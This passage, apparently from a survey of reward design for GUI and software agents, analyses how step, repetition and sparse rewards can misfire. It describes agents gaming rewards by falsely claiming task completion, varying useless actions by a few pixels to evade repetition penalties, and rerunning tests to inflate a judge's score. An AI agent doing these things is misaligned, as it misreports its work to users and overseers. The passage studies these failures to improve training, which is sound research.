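If D = 1 and S = 20, an agent that exits at step 5 loses 0.75 points, and one that exits at step 19 loses 0.05. This encourages the agent to keep trying, but it also means an agent stuck at step 5 scores better by looping until the limit than by exiting. If the deduction also applies to failure reports, it discourages the right response to an impossible task.

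*Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) pushes in the opposite direction by suppressing a failed run more strongly the more wrong steps it contains. In its example, two runs go wrong at the same point. One ends immediately, while the other continues with useless actions and is suppressed more strongly. This discourages wandering but treats stopping too early as the milder error.

An agent that quits too early needs the first approach, and one that wanders needs the second. Neither formula gives a false claim of completion at the last step a clearly lower reward than running out of steps. Without that difference, as the earlier calculations showed, a reward encourages false claims.

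### How these rewards can misfire

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a dilemma in reward design. An agent learns slowly if rewards are rare, but if it gets them at every step, it may learn to collect them without doing the task.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trains agents to navigate between simulated screens. In the training on whole runs, an agent earns 1 point if it reaches the target screen and nothing otherwise. The researchers say this sparse reward encourages exploration. Under a reward like this, an agent that wrongly declares the task complete scores the same as one that runs out of steps.

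A repetition penalty can then encourage an agent to stop early. Suppose the agent loses 0.05 points for each repeat and expects ten more repeats before it finds a way out. It would lose half a point by continuing, so if a false completion carries no penalty, the agent should claim success unless it has at least a 50% chance of finishing the task.

The agent could also avoid the penalty by varying its actions trivially, for example by clicking a few pixels away or scrolling slightly before each attempt. WebGym's rule gives little incentive for this because only successful runs earn credit, but if each exact repeat incurs a deduction, the agent benefits from variation immediately. These studies did not test this prediction, which is based on the rules.

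Rewarding recovery can create loops. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains agents that work with software commands, and part of the reward can depend on repeated attempts to fix a problem and try again. A model judges these attempts, and an agent can get a good score from it by rerunning the same test command several times. To counter this, the paper adds a separate check that deducts a point for such repetition. The check never awards points, so the agent can't gain reward by exploiting it.

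A developer who trains against loops should measure them with a different rule from the one used in training. *MobileWeave* counted identical actions on unchanged screens, which is close to the rule that triggered its recovery examples, so a model that had only learned to vary its useless actions would also have appeared to loop less. Success also rose, so this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But a model can also shorten its loops by claiming success sooner, and the comparison doesn't report false completions.
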